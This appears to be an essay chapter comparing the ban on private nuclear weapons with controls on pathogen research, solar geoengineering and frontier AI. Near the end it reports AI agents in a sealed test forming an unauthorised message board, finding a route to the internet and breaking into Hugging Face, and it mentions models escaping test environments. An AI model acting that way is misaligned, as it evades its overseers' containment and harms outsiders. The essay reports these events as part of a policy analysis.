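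| Owning a gun | Often not | A few deaths | Unlikely for any one gun | Partly, with safe storage | Disputed |
| Refusing a measles vaccine | Some people can't | A local outbreak, with some deaths | Depends on how many others refuse | Only partly | Disputed |
| Running a home chemistry laboratory | Close neighbours can't | Fire, explosion or poisoning | Depends on the chemicals | Usually, if quantities are small | Personal for mild chemicals, collective for dangerous ones |
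| Running a high-containment pathogen laboratory | Not if the microbe spreads between people | A pandemic | Unlikely, but people dispute the odds | Usually, though an escape may be irreversible | Collective |
| Training a frontier AI model | No | Disputed, up to human extinction | Unknown | Disputed | Collective if the danger is real |

Skydiving is the easiest case. Mill imagined a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, anyone may pull him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is only risky, a sane adult who has been warned may cross it. The same applies to a skydiver, who has been warned of the danger. Her family's fear is a good reason for them to plead with her, but it does not entitle them to stop her. Jumping into a packed stadium would be different, because she could hurt spectators who have not agreed to the risk.

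Guns, like the poisons Mill discussed, have innocent uses as well as murderous ones. Mill would have let the state ban a poison that was good only for murder. For other poisons, he opposed requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, but he accepted a register of the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose. He also thought the law could place special restrictions on someone who had been violent while drunk. Gun registers and bans on gun ownership by violent offenders follow the same reasoning.

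Opponents of stricter gun rules say that the danger comes from the few owners who decide to shoot someone, and that other owners use guns to protect themselves. Supporters answer that nobody can dodge a stray bullet and that punishing the killer does not help the victim. The answers to the four questions support some public rules but do not settle how strict those rules should be.

Refusing a vaccine concerns the refuser's own body, but it can also endanger others if the disease spreads between people. Refusing a tetanus vaccine is largely a personal choice, because people catch tetanus through contaminated wounds and do not pass it on. Measles, however, spreads through the air, and infected people can pass it on for several days before the rash appears, so even a careful person may infect a baby too young for the vaccine. One refusal in a well-vaccinated town adds very little risk, but thousands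 can cause an outbreak.

Measles vaccination also reverses the usual dispute, because the person creating the risk, rather than the outsiders, is the one refusing. A veto over that refusal would let outsiders vaccinate people against their will. Many people who think the choice affects the public would therefore keep unvaccinated children out of school during an outbreak but would not vaccinate anyone by force.

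The danger a home laboratory poses to others depends more on the chemicals than on the room. A hobbyist can safely grow salt crystals in a block of flats, but making nitroglycerine there endangers everyone in the building. The public can control the purchase of a few dangerous substances, much as Mill proposed for poisons, without restricting the rest of the hobby.

High-containment laboratories use filtered air and strict staff routines to keep dangerous microbes inside. Defenders and opponents of these laboratories argue mostly about how often the precautions fail and whether the research is worth the risk. Which outsiders have a stake also depends on the microbe. Anthrax does not normally spread between people, so an escape would mainly affect the surrounding area. An escaped influenza virus could reach other countries, and a local planning board has no authority to accept that risk for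 people there.

Training a frontier AI model, one of the most capable of its time, is the most disputed case because people disagree about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe. Someone who thinks catastrophe is impossible will see an ordinary business, while someone who accepts Hubinger's odds of over 10 percent will find it hard to name anything more obviously the public's concern.

The company should not settle this disagreement by itself. Dewey argued that the groups that carry out a transaction cannot supervise its effects on outsiders, which is why the public needs officials. But an outsider's fear is not enough to settle it either, so it seems reasonable to ask for evidence from people who know the technology. Anthropic's warning to its investors is some evidence, although companies also list remote risks to protect themselves from lawsuits. The warning and the estimates of Anthropic's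 own researchers are together a good reason for an outside investigation, but they do not prove that training should stop.

People also disagree about whether an AI model can be contained. While the model stays on the company's computers, staff can switch it off, unless it has learned to deceive them. Once the company lets anyone download it, nobody can collect all the copies. A public veto therefore has to come before the model is released, and perhaps before training begins.

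### Using a technology and building it

Using a technology and building it are different choices, though people arguing about freedom often treat them as the same. Asking a chatbot to improve a love letter is about as personal a choice as asking a friend. Asking it how to poison a reservoir is not a personal choice, but the threat to other people comes from the user, as with a gun. Training the model can endanger people even if every customer uses it responsibly, because the model may do something its makers never intended.

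The dangerous step differs from one technology to another. A gun factory is fairly safe for its neighbours, and most of the danger comes from what people do with the guns. With an engineered virus, the danger begins when a scientist creates it, before anyone uses it. AI can be dangerous at both steps. A disaster could happen during training, which rules for users would not prevent, and a customer could misuse the finished model even if the developer had a licence to train it.

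A man who says the government should not control what he asks his computer has a good argument about using models, but it does not help a company that wants to build a more dangerous one, even if he would like to buy it. The nurse's complaint about building such a model likewise gives her no say over what Californians ask a safe one. A user who downloads a model and retrains it to remove its safeguards has become a builder too, even if he does all the work on a computer at home.

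## Why private nuclear weapons are banned, and what that proves

No company may own an atomic bomb, and almost nobody objects. People who want public control of AI often start from this ban because it seems to show that everyone already accepts a limit on what private owners may build. How much the ban shows depends on why governments imposed it while keeping bombs of their own.

### How the American government came to own the bomb

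Nobody ever had to take a nuclear bomb away from a private owner. The physics came largely from universities, and for a while the physicists decided for themselves what to keep secret. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* describes how Leo Szilard and others began withholding papers in 1940 so that German scientists would not read them. One unpublished result was that graphite would work very well in a reactor. German researchers got this measurement wrong, gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. But the bomb was a government project, which the army took over in June 1942. Companies such as DuPont ran plants for the army but owned no bombs.

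The U.S. Congress made this arrangement permanent in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. The act put a civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge, after many of the bomb's inventors had opposed a bill that would have continued military control (National WWII Museum, *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*). The commission owned all the country's fissionable material, meaning plutonium, enriched uranium and anything else that could release large amounts of energy in a chain reaction. It also owned every plant that could make enough of this material for a bomb within a reasonable time. Universities could borrow small amounts for research, but never enough for a weapon. Nobody could make or acquire an atomic weapon without the commission's authority, and the commission itself could make one only with the president's consent, renewed every year.

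The ban did affect a little private property. Congress cancelled patents on inventions useful only for making bombs or their fuel, and it promised "just compensation" to the patent holders and to anyone who already owned fissionable material. Only a liability rule protected these owners, so they could not refuse to give up their property. They were few, and they had no large business to lose. A government that did the same to an AI company in 2026 would be taking a working business from its shareholders and disrupting the plans of millions of customers.

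In 1954 Congress opened the nuclear industry to private companies but kept the ban on private weapons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Formative Years of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-62* says the earlier law had created a virtual government monopoly, while the new one made a commercial nuclear industry an urgent national goal. A company with a licence could now own a reactor, although the government owned the fuel until 1964, according to the encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*. *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* of the U.S. Code still forbids anyone to make, possess or use an atomic weapon, with an exception for the government's own programme, and still requires a licence to own a reactor.

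Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that a nuclear power station can run without anyone enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from used fuel. This makes it easier for a government to allow power stations while forbidding those steps toward a bomb.

The licensing body had conflicting duties, however. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Our History*, Congress told the Atomic Energy Commission, which could refuse a reactor on the public's behalf, both to encourage nuclear power and to regulate its safety. The commission had both jobs for 20 years, until Congress broke it up in 1974, partly to separate them.

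### Secrets that nobody has to stamp

Congress restricted information about nuclear weapons as well as the material used to make them. "Restricted data" covers information about how to design, make or use atomic weapons, produce their fuel, or get energy from it. A document is normally secret only if an official decides it is, but restricted data is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it, so specialists call it "born classified". This applies even to work the government had nothing to do with. Quist notes that people without a security clearance could in principle produce restricted data themselves and then have no right to keep it.

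For years, people did what the government asked. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article by Hans Bethe about the hydrogen bomb and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s four companies abandoned their research on centrifuges for enriching uranium.

In February 1979, *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy an article by a freelance writer, Howard Morland, on how a hydrogen bomb works, and asked officials to check its accuracy. They replied that it contained secrets and offered to help rewrite those parts. The editors decided to print it anyway, and the government sued. *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979) explains that the government's case was new because it only had to show that the article met the legal definition of restricted data and that the magazine had the state of mind the law required. It did not have to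 show that anyone had leaked the information or that an official had ever classified it.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), a federal judge named Warren (not the Warren who criticised Nozick) stopped a magazine from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. He did not think readers would make bombs at home, because a hydrogen bomb needs a large industry and a team of talented scientists. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get the bomb sooner. He judged that wrongly allowing publication would be a worse mistake than wrongly stopping it, because people could later restore the freedom of the press but could not undo a nuclear war that the article might help to cause.

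People who want to ban other dangerous projects reason as Warren did. The weakness in this reasoning is that he compared how bad the mistakes would be without estimating how likely they were. If judges could suppress an article about weapons just by imagining the worst result, they could suppress most such articles. Warren did have some evidence, because he had read the experts' statements and concluded that the article contained important ideas that were not public. But he also admitted that wise and patriotic experts disagreed with each other.

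No higher court ruled on the decision. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that included a diagram of a hydrogen bomb and a list of its main parts. The government dropped its case, and the magazine ran Morland's article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*.

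The case shows how hard it is to veto an idea, since anyone with a photocopier can spread a design, while a bomb factory is large and hard to hide. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the case as an example of one party acting alone where others had held back. Only four governments are thought to have known the secret, and each had decided to keep it.

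The rule is still law, although the government has only once sued a private party for refusing to comply. In 2001, officials used it to classify a private company's method of separating isotopes with lasers. A Federation of American Scientists review of Alex Wellerstein's history of nuclear secrecy calls the policy "constitutionally questionable".

### The plan to take the bomb away from everyone

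In June 1946, while Congress was still working on its law, the United States proposed to put the bomb under international control. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) described an authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity that threatened world security and license the harmless ones. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives. This monopoly would make cheating easier to spot. Inspectors who found a large uranium plant run by anybody else would know it was illegal without having to guess what its owners intended. Once the system was working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

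Under Baruch's plan, running a dangerous nuclear project without a licence would be an international crime. According to OSTI's *International Control*, he took most of the plan from an earlier American report, which had left out punishment to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch insisted on penalties that no government could block. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could each veto action by the United Nations Security Council, and he wanted no veto on punishing countries that broke their promises about the bomb.

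The veto Baruch opposed would have protected builders rather than outsiders. If one of the five powers with a veto secretly built a bomb factory, it could vote against its own punishment and carry on, even if every other country disagreed. Baruch wanted outsiders to be able to stop a dangerous project, so he had to stop its owner from vetoing the penalty. An international veto over AI would have the same problem if the countries with the largest AI companies could block enforcement against themselves.

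Delegates applauded the speech but privately called the clause on vetoes "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved its report, which included Baruch's proposals, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed the Security Council's approval, where the Soviet Union had a veto, and it went no further.

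Daalder thinks the plan failed because it asked the only country with the bomb to give up its advantage in return for a promise. The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, made nearly the opposite complaint, that the plan would preserve the American monopoly. According to the history *The Manhattan Project*, the Americans would have reduced their stock only in stages, as each part of the control system took effect, whereas the Soviets wanted the bomb banned first.

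Better wording might not have helped. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build his own bomb in August 1945, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*. Andrei Gromyko, who negotiated for the Soviets, said 40 years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not either.

Governments later settled for less in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. The five countries that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967, the same five that have a veto in the Security Council, promised to negotiate towards disarmament but did not have to disarm at once. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to let inspectors check their nuclear plants, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea announced in 2003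 that it was leaving, and later tested a bomb.

### The nuclear analogy, step by step

Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, applied this history to AI in August 2026. His argument has five steps:

1. Governments do not allow companies to build, own or sell nuclear weapons.
2. They are right, because some dangers are too catastrophic and irreversible to leave to competition between companies.
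3. The most capable AI may be dangerous on a similar scale.
4. Technologies that are dangerous in the same way should come under the same rule.
5. Governments should therefore control the most capable AI, and probably own it.

The evidence that AI is so dangerous comes mainly from the people who build it. Daalder cites Dario Amodei, who wrote that the most powerful systems may come to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft or cars. He also cites news that summer from Anthropic and OpenAI that their models had escaped from test environments and broken into the systems of companies uninvolved in the tests. These incidents hurt outsiders without their consent, but did far less harm than a nuclear explosion would.

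Even if AI is that dangerous, some of Daalder's examples support licensing AI developers rather than nationalising them. He mentions new medicines, which companies must test for years before selling, and civilian nuclear power, which operates under licences and inspections. In both cases a company can own a dangerous product if it satisfies a regulator.

Nearly everyone agrees with the ban on private nuclear weapons, but people can agree for different reasons, and what else they should want to ban depends on the reason. The second step of the argument is therefore less safe than this agreement makes it look.

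### Four reasons for one ban

Daalder argues that no private owner should have a nuclear weapon because it is powerful enough to destroy a city. By this reasoning, no company should own a virus that could start a pandemic, or an AI system that really could kill millions of people.

Destructive power can't be the whole reason for the ban. If it were, the law would limit the size of an explosion whatever caused it, but the law bans even small nuclear weapons. The Davy Crockett, which American soldiers could fire from a jeep, had the explosive force of roughly 20 tons of TNT. The ammonium nitrate that blew up in the port of Beirut in 2020 had the force of several hundred tons, and businesses in many countries may legally store the same chemical. In 1984, gas from a privately run pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and governments responded by tightening the rules for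 private chemical plants rather than banning them.

Perhaps the difference is that nobody has an honest private use for a nuclear weapon. Ammonium nitrate is a fertiliser, and pesticides protect crops, but a bomb looks more like the poison Mill imagined, which has no innocent use. This reason explains why the US Congress forbade private bombs but licensed private reactors. It would also justify banning private stocks of nerve gas, but not AI, which people use for all sorts of harmless work. It might not justify banning research on dangerous viruses if the research helped to make vaccines.

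One difficulty is that governments do claim a defensive use for their nuclear weapons, which is to deter attackers. If deterrence is a good enough reason for France to have them, we need to explain why it isn't good enough for a very rich company with enemies. Nuclear explosives have also been considered for civilian use, as American officials once hoped to dig canals and harbours with them.

The libertarian economist Murray Rothbard offered a reason that does not depend on usefulness. In a 1963 essay, excerpted in Mises Daily's *A Libertarian Theory of War*, he began with the rule that people may use violence only against someone who has attacked a person or their property. If Smith robs Jones, Jones may chase him but may not fire a machine gun into a crowd to stop him, because the people in the crowd have done nothing wrong. A rifle or a bow can hit Smith alone, but a nuclear weapon almost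 always kills innocent people too, so Rothbard concluded that nobody could justify using one or even threatening to.

The argument matters because Rothbard believed in private property as strongly as anybody, yet it rules out a private bomb. It would also rule out germ warfare and, Rothbard thought, conventional bombing from the air. He made no exception for governments. He thought the American government had no more right to a nuclear arsenal than DuPont did, and he considered nuclear disarmament the most important political goal in the world. Someone who accepts his reason for banning private nuclear weapons therefore can't use it to defend a government monopoly on them.

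Rothbard's argument is less helpful against a company whose work could kill people by accident. A general who bombs a city knows that he will kill people, but a company that trains an AI model or stores a virus expects to kill nobody. His rule would apply to the company only if exposing people to the risk of an accident counted as violence, and he does not argue in the essay that it does. A libertarian could therefore oppose private bombs and still let a careless laboratory stay open until it hurt someone.

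Governments also have a selfish reason for the ban. A company with a nuclear weapon could refuse to pay its taxes or obey a court. Noah Smith makes this argument about AI, and it also applies to the bomb. There is some evidence that Congress thought this way in 1946. It called "the common defense and security" its "paramount objective", ahead of raising the standard of living, although it also told the Atomic Energy Commission to protect people's health and guard against explosions.

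A government that fears private rivals has reason to forbid private armies too, and to worry about any AI that could overpower its forces, even one that posed no danger to ordinary people abroad. But it would have little reason to fear a laboratory whose virus might leak, because an accident would not give the owner power over anyone. It would also have a motive to take over a dangerous technology and keep developing it, as the American government did with the atomic bomb.

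Most supporters of the ban probably accept more than one of these reasons. All of them apply fairly well to nuclear weapons, which may be why the ban is so popular. They apply unevenly to AI, which may be destructive and may threaten governments but is also useful. People who cite the ban as a precedent for AI therefore need to defend the reason they rely on, as well as the ban itself.

### Government ownership without the outsiders' consent

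This history weakens the view that builders may make whatever they like as long as they pay for any harm. Congress banned private ownership of a whole class of property before any private owner had hurt anyone with it, and few people today think the ban wronged companies that might have wanted to sell bombs. That is a strong precedent for letting the public forbid a technology in advance, or license a safer form of it.

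The ban on private nuclear weapons is no precedent for giving each person at risk a veto, because the government never asked those people for permission to use its own. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. The explosion was more than twice as powerful as the bomb's designers had expected. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Public ownership of the bomb did not protect the islanders or the fishermen.

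The ban has probably still made outsiders safer. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, and nine governments are easier to watch and bargain with than hundreds of companies would be. But those governments together hold about 12,000 warheads, enough to endanger people everywhere. In 2017, 122 countries voted to adopt a treaty that would ban nuclear weapons for everyone, but none of the nine has joined it.

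If the European Union bought Anthropic, as Daalder suggests, the company would answer to governments that represent about one in 18 of the world's people. The nurse would not be one of those people, so she would have to hope that the new owners treated AI more cautiously than the nuclear powers have treated nuclear weapons.

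## How far the nuclear comparison fits pathogens, climate engineering and AI

Governments can ban private nuclear weapons because the weapons are very dangerous and hardly anyone can build one in secret. People who compare another technology with the bomb often confuse how dangerous it is with how easy it is to control. Murder by poison was just as wrong before chemists learned to detect arsenic in a corpse, even though poisoners often got away with it.

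Some differences from nuclear weapons weaken the case for control. People lose more from a ban if the technology cures diseases, and they risk less without one if its effects wear off within a year. But a technology that is easy to copy or hide is harder to control and just as dangerous, so the nurse in Nairobi has no reason to drop her complaint. A government still has to consider whether it can enforce a ban, because one it cannot enforce may stop only the most careful builders.

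| | Nuclear weapons | Pathogen research | Dimming the sun | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the inputs scarce and traceable? | Yes, bomb-grade uranium and plutonium | Mostly not, because microbes multiply | Sulphur is cheap, but suitable aircraft are rare | Advanced chips are scarce, but data and know-how are not |
| Can outsiders see the facilities? | Usually | Often not | Yes, for a worldwide programme | They can see large data centres, but not what runs in them |
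| Is it easy to copy? | No | Yes, for someone with a sample | The method is, but a fleet is not | Yes, once anyone can download the model |
| Does it have civilian benefits? | Almost none | Disputed | Possibly large | Large |
| Who builds it? | Governments | Universities, governments and some companies | Researchers and a few start-ups | Mostly companies |
| Does harm come from building or use? | Mostly use | Building, through escapes, and deliberate use | Use | Both |
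| How certain is the danger? | Proven in 1945 | Escapes have killed people, but the odds of a pandemic are disputed | Side effects are likely, but their size is uncertain | Small harms have happened, but catastrophe is disputed |

### Dangerous pathogens

The smallpox virus is the pathogen most comparable to a private nuclear weapon. The disease no longer exists in nature, and the only known samples of the virus are in two government laboratories, in the United States and Russia. In 2004 the US Congress made possessing the virus without the government's permission a crime with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The same act toughened the penalties for private atomic weapons.

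Congress could impose such a strict ban because no business depended on the virus and its danger was beyond doubt. In 1978, a year after the last natural case, medical photographer Janet Parker caught smallpox at the University of Birmingham in England and died. The virus came from a laboratory on the floor below her, and she had no part in its research.

Most arguments about pathogens concern work that is easier to defend. Gain-of-function research gives a microbe new abilities, and the disputed experiments are those that could make it deadlier or more contagious. Defenders hope to learn which viruses might cause the next pandemic and so help prevent it. Critics doubt that this knowledge has helped much and point out that a lab accident could start a pandemic.

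A stored nuclear weapon rarely kills anyone unless somebody decides to use it, but a virus can escape from a laboratory by accident. This difference strengthens the case for control, because the public has to act before the experiment rather than before an attack. The possible benefits of virus research weaken the case for an outright ban, since a country that banned all work on dangerous viruses would also lose vaccines.

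A rule that catches only the dangerous pathogen experiments is hard to write. Nuclear inspectors can look for bomb-grade enrichment, as Klyman and Piliero observe, but no comparable step separates studying how a disease spreads from helping it to spread. In May 2025 President Trump paused federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, a deadline they missed. Meanwhile the National Institutes of Health, which pays for much of the country's medical research, suspended dozens of studies, including some on tuberculosis.

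A pause in federal funding can stop a university laboratory that depends on grants, but not a company that spends its own money. To address this gap, the president's order also called for a plan to cover privately funded research. Private laboratories must already register with the government before holding listed pathogens, such as the Ebola virus. This requirement works much like a nuclear licence for those pathogens, but it is less help against new ones.

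Governments have even less control over the results. In 2011 two teams altered a bird flu virus so that it could spread between mammals, and an American advisory board asked the journals to leave out the methods. The board changed its mind a few months later, and both papers appeared in 2012. The Dutch government made one of the scientists get an export licence before he sent his paper to an American journal, but biology has no equivalent of the American rule that makes nuclear bomb designs secret as soon as someone conceives them.

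Licensing, as used in nuclear policy, also suits most research on dangerous pathogens, while a ban makes sense for a few organisms. Controls on inputs are a weaker fit. Many companies that make DNA to order check their customers and what they are buying, but these checks have been largely voluntary. Inspectors also can't tell whether some of a virus is missing by weighing it, as they can with nuclear material.

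### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things are left- or right-handed, like gloves. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be built from their mirror images. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against making one, because it might evade the immune defences of people, animals and plants, which have evolved to recognise molecules of the usual handedness. It might also have few natural enemies. Some of the scientists had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

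The scientists asked that nobody create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for the work. They thought creating the bacteria would take at least another ten years. In 2025 a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium. Neither the scientists nor the committee can enforce these recommendations, so a private laboratory that ignored them might not break any law.

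The case for a ban is nevertheless stronger for mirror cells than for most gain-of-function research. Mirror molecules may make useful medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without a living mirror cell. A ban on the cells would do patients little harm, and no owner would lose anything.

The danger from mirror bacteria is much less certain than that from a nuclear weapon, however. Physicists could test a bomb in a desert, but nobody can safely release a mirror bacterium to see whether it spreads. The warning is based on what biologists know about ordinary immune systems, and some of them think mirror organisms would struggle to survive because most of the available food would have the wrong molecular handedness. This uncertainty would be a good reason to allow the work if the benefits were large or the damage reversible. Neither seems to be true, so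 even a small chance that the 38 scientists are right justifies waiting.

The harder dispute in mirror biology is over how early research should stop. A ban on the finished organism would leave laboratories free to make every part of it, but a ban on the parts would also stop some harmless chemistry. Nuclear law deals with this problem by letting universities hold small amounts of material that would be dangerous in bulk. A similar rule for mirror biology would require biologists to agree on which parts would bring a laboratory close to making a living cell, which they have not yet done.

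### Private firms that want to cool the planet

Make Sunsets, an American start-up founded in 2022, releases balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to people who want to offset their emissions. Its founders began launching them in Mexico without asking the government. In January 2023 Mexico announced that it would ban such experiments, partly because nobody had consulted local people. The company moved its launches to the United States and released balloons from Reno the next month.

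Make Sunsets' balloons are too small to endanger anyone through the climate, so it would be absurd today to treat the company's founders like people with a private nuclear bomb. When Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, it put about 15 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the upper atmosphere and cooled the world by about half a degree Celsius. At 1.5 kilograms a balloon, the company would need ten billion balloons to release as much.

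Stardust, a company based in Israel and the United States, has much larger ambitions. Its chief executive, Yanai Yedvab, used to be deputy chief scientist of Israel's Atomic Energy Commission. In 2025 the company raised $60 million to develop its own reflective particle and the equipment to spread and monitor it. It planned its first tests outside the laboratory for 2026. It says it would cool the planet only if governments asked it to.

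Even if Stardust keeps that promise, its investors make money only if some government says yes. Ash Murphy and Mario Prost, two law lecturers, warn in the Planetary Security Initiative's *Hacking the planet* (2025) that patents and company ties give some researchers a financial stake in the technology they are assessing. They want to limit commercial firms' influence, and they say the lack of public debate is arguably a greater risk than the technology.

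Public money doesn't guarantee public debate either. In spring 2025 the British government agency ARIA approved funding for outdoor climate engineering trials. Murphy and Prost complain that ARIA is exempt from freedom of information law and may pay for experiments abroad, where the rules might be looser. People living near a trial abroad could be outsiders to a foreign government's project, just as the nurse is an outsider to a company's.

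American officials have responded to the private firms with questions and bans. In April 2025 the head of the Environmental Protection Agency demanded that Make Sunsets explain what it was releasing. Tennessee had already outlawed the deliberate release of substances to change the weather or sunlight, and Florida made it a felony in 2025. Some supporters of these laws believed a conspiracy theory that aircraft trails are secret chemical sprays. The laws offer less protection than they seem to, because particles released over Nevada could drift into Florida.

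Large-scale cooling would be easier to detect than a secret bomb programme. A company would have to fly specially built aircraft at high altitude for years, and satellites would detect the haze. Sulphur is cheap and the basic method is public, so restricting access to either would achieve little, but governments could control the flights.

Two other differences weaken the case for a ban. Dimming the sun might save many lives in hot countries, perhaps including the nurse's. The particles also fall out of the air within a year or two, so people could stop if the rains failed. But stopping would be dangerous if the haze had been offsetting a lot of warming, because temperatures would rise quickly. The choice would therefore become harder to reverse the longer the programme lasted.

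The ban on private nuclear bombs is a poor model for climate engineering, but the comparison holds very well for outsiders' stake in the outcome. A bomb mostly threatens the people near its target, while a cooling programme would alter the weather for everyone by design. A small trial might need only a permit and public notice. A worldwide programme should require prior agreement from governments representing the people affected, which no law currently demands. A 1977 treaty forbids countries from altering the environment as a weapon but allows it for peaceful purposes.

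The nurse has slightly more say over solar geoengineering than over AI. The United Nations Environment Assembly meets in her city, and African environment ministers have called for an agreement not to use the technology. Yet the assembly failed to agree in 2019, when the United States opposed outside oversight, and again in 2024, when several countries feared that even an expert panel would make the technology seem normal. Murphy and Prost suggest that the Security Council could take over, as it has dealt with nuclear weapons. But it would face the problem Baruch saw in 1946, because any of the five permanent members could veto action against its own programme.

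### What Amodei said about nuclear material

The best-known recent comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is one sentence about the future in Amodei's June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. For the moment, Amodei wrote, the best comparison was with cars, aircraft and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if companies make them badly. He proposed rules like the Federal Aviation Administration's. Independent testers would check whether the most powerful models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, escape human control, or speed up research that makes those dangers worse. The government could then block or reverse a release.

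He then added that a time might come, "perhaps relatively soon", when the most powerful systems would look "more like weaponizable nuclear materials". He thought this might call for harsher measures but did not say which, and warned against getting ahead of events. As an example, he mentioned severe biological threats, where attackers have a strong advantage over defenders.

Others have been less careful with the condition. Daalder quotes the sentence with its "may", but then says that Amodei calls the technology comparably dangerous. A September 2026 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, which the news site Minval carried in Russian, omits the condition and presents him as already describing the most powerful models this way.

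Amodei's essay makes a second nuclear comparison, about power rather than safety. He believes AI will reorder world politics "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so", and wants democracies to share advanced chips with one another and keep them from their adversaries. A government that fears AI as it fears loose plutonium will want to slow its companies down, but one that sees AI as the key to military power may urge them to hurry, as the American government did with the Manhattan Project.

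The motives of Anthropic's CEO are open to question. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of seeking strict rules to protect its lead, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. His evidence therefore needs checking, but it shouldn't be dismissed, because someone who profits from warning of a danger can still be right about it. The proposed remedy also needs scrutiny, because a licence would leave Anthropic in business and could keep out smaller rivals.

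### The case against the comparison

*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025), an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers, makes the most systematic case against applying the nuclear comparison to AI. It responds to people such as Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had suggested an international agency for AI modelled on the one that inspects nuclear plants.

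Horowitz and Kahn's strongest argument against control is that AI is more widely useful than nuclear technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is the bomb. AI has uses in almost every industry and is not itself a weapon, so a ban would deprive doctors and shopkeepers of a tool as well as terrorists. Horowitz and Kahn add that nobody regulates physics degrees as weapons, even though training more physicists also makes it easier for a country to build a bomb.

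The example of the physicists is less convincing, because a physics graduate has to sleep, can refuse an order and cannot work in a million places at once. But the broader point about usefulness still holds.

Horowitz and Kahn also argue that AI has no equivalent of plutonium, an input that one group can keep from everybody else. Chips come closest, since in 2025 one Taiwanese company made nearly all the most advanced ones, using machines from a single Dutch firm. But smugglers were getting chips into China, Chinese firms were catching up, and developers needed fewer chips as algorithms improved. Klyman and Piliero are more hopeful about chips, though they agree that little can stop a model from spreading once its developer releases it openly.

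All of this makes control harder without making AI any safer. The nurse would worry more about a virus that anyone could copy than about one locked in a vault, and the same goes for a dangerous model. Easy copying also leaves a gap in Amodei's proposal, because a government cannot reverse the release of a model that people have already downloaded.

Finding advanced chips is also weaker evidence of dangerous intent than finding bomb-grade uranium. An inspector who finds a secret stock of the uranium can be fairly sure that somebody wants a bomb, but a building full of chips may belong to a company that supplies computing to a hospital. Controlling chips would therefore mean licensing many innocent users and checking what they run, as the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would do for large groups of chips.

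The last difference Horowitz and Kahn identify between nuclear weapons and AI is strategic. Even one old-fashioned nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner, so the important distinction is whether a country has the bomb at all. AI's benefits are more gradual, because an old model gives its owner little and each better model gives somewhat more. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might one day give its first owner a lasting advantage, but they call the idea ambiguous and unproven.

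If AI improves gradually, no single model marks the point where a useful product becomes something like a bomb. That weakens the case for banning the whole technology and makes it hard to decide where to set a narrower limit. Licensing works better, because testers can examine each new model. But gradual progress does not show that the danger stays small, since many small increases can add up to a large one.

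### A test that got out

The events that most strengthened the case for the comparison came a year after Horowitz and Kahn wrote. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents in a sealed computer environment a task that the designers thought was impossible. The agents set up an unauthorised message board, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and formed teams. They then found a weakness that let them reach the internet, and broke into the company Hugging Face to get the information they needed.

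Hugging Face was an outsider to the test, and no customer had misused the system. The harm came from building and testing it, as it would if a virus escaped from a lab. Engineers can build a better-sealed test environment, but rules for users could not have prevented this break-in.

Writing in the security magazine War on the Rocks, Gibbons compares the handling of AI models with what the American military calls surety, the practice of keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under positive control. Soldiers guard the weapons, and technical locks prevent unauthorised use. AI companies, by contrast, earn money by spreading their products as widely and quickly as they can. Gibbons concludes that if AI models are as dangerous as some experts believe, they should get the same protection as nuclear weapons, but doubts whether that is possible.

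She finds the comparison useful for another reason. An American president can order a nuclear attack alone, and many Americans dislike giving one person so much power. The head of an AI company can also make a decision that might eventually harm millions. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him and officers can refuse an illegal order, while an AI executive answers mainly to investors. This difference strengthens the case for public control.

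### What nuclear history can offer AI

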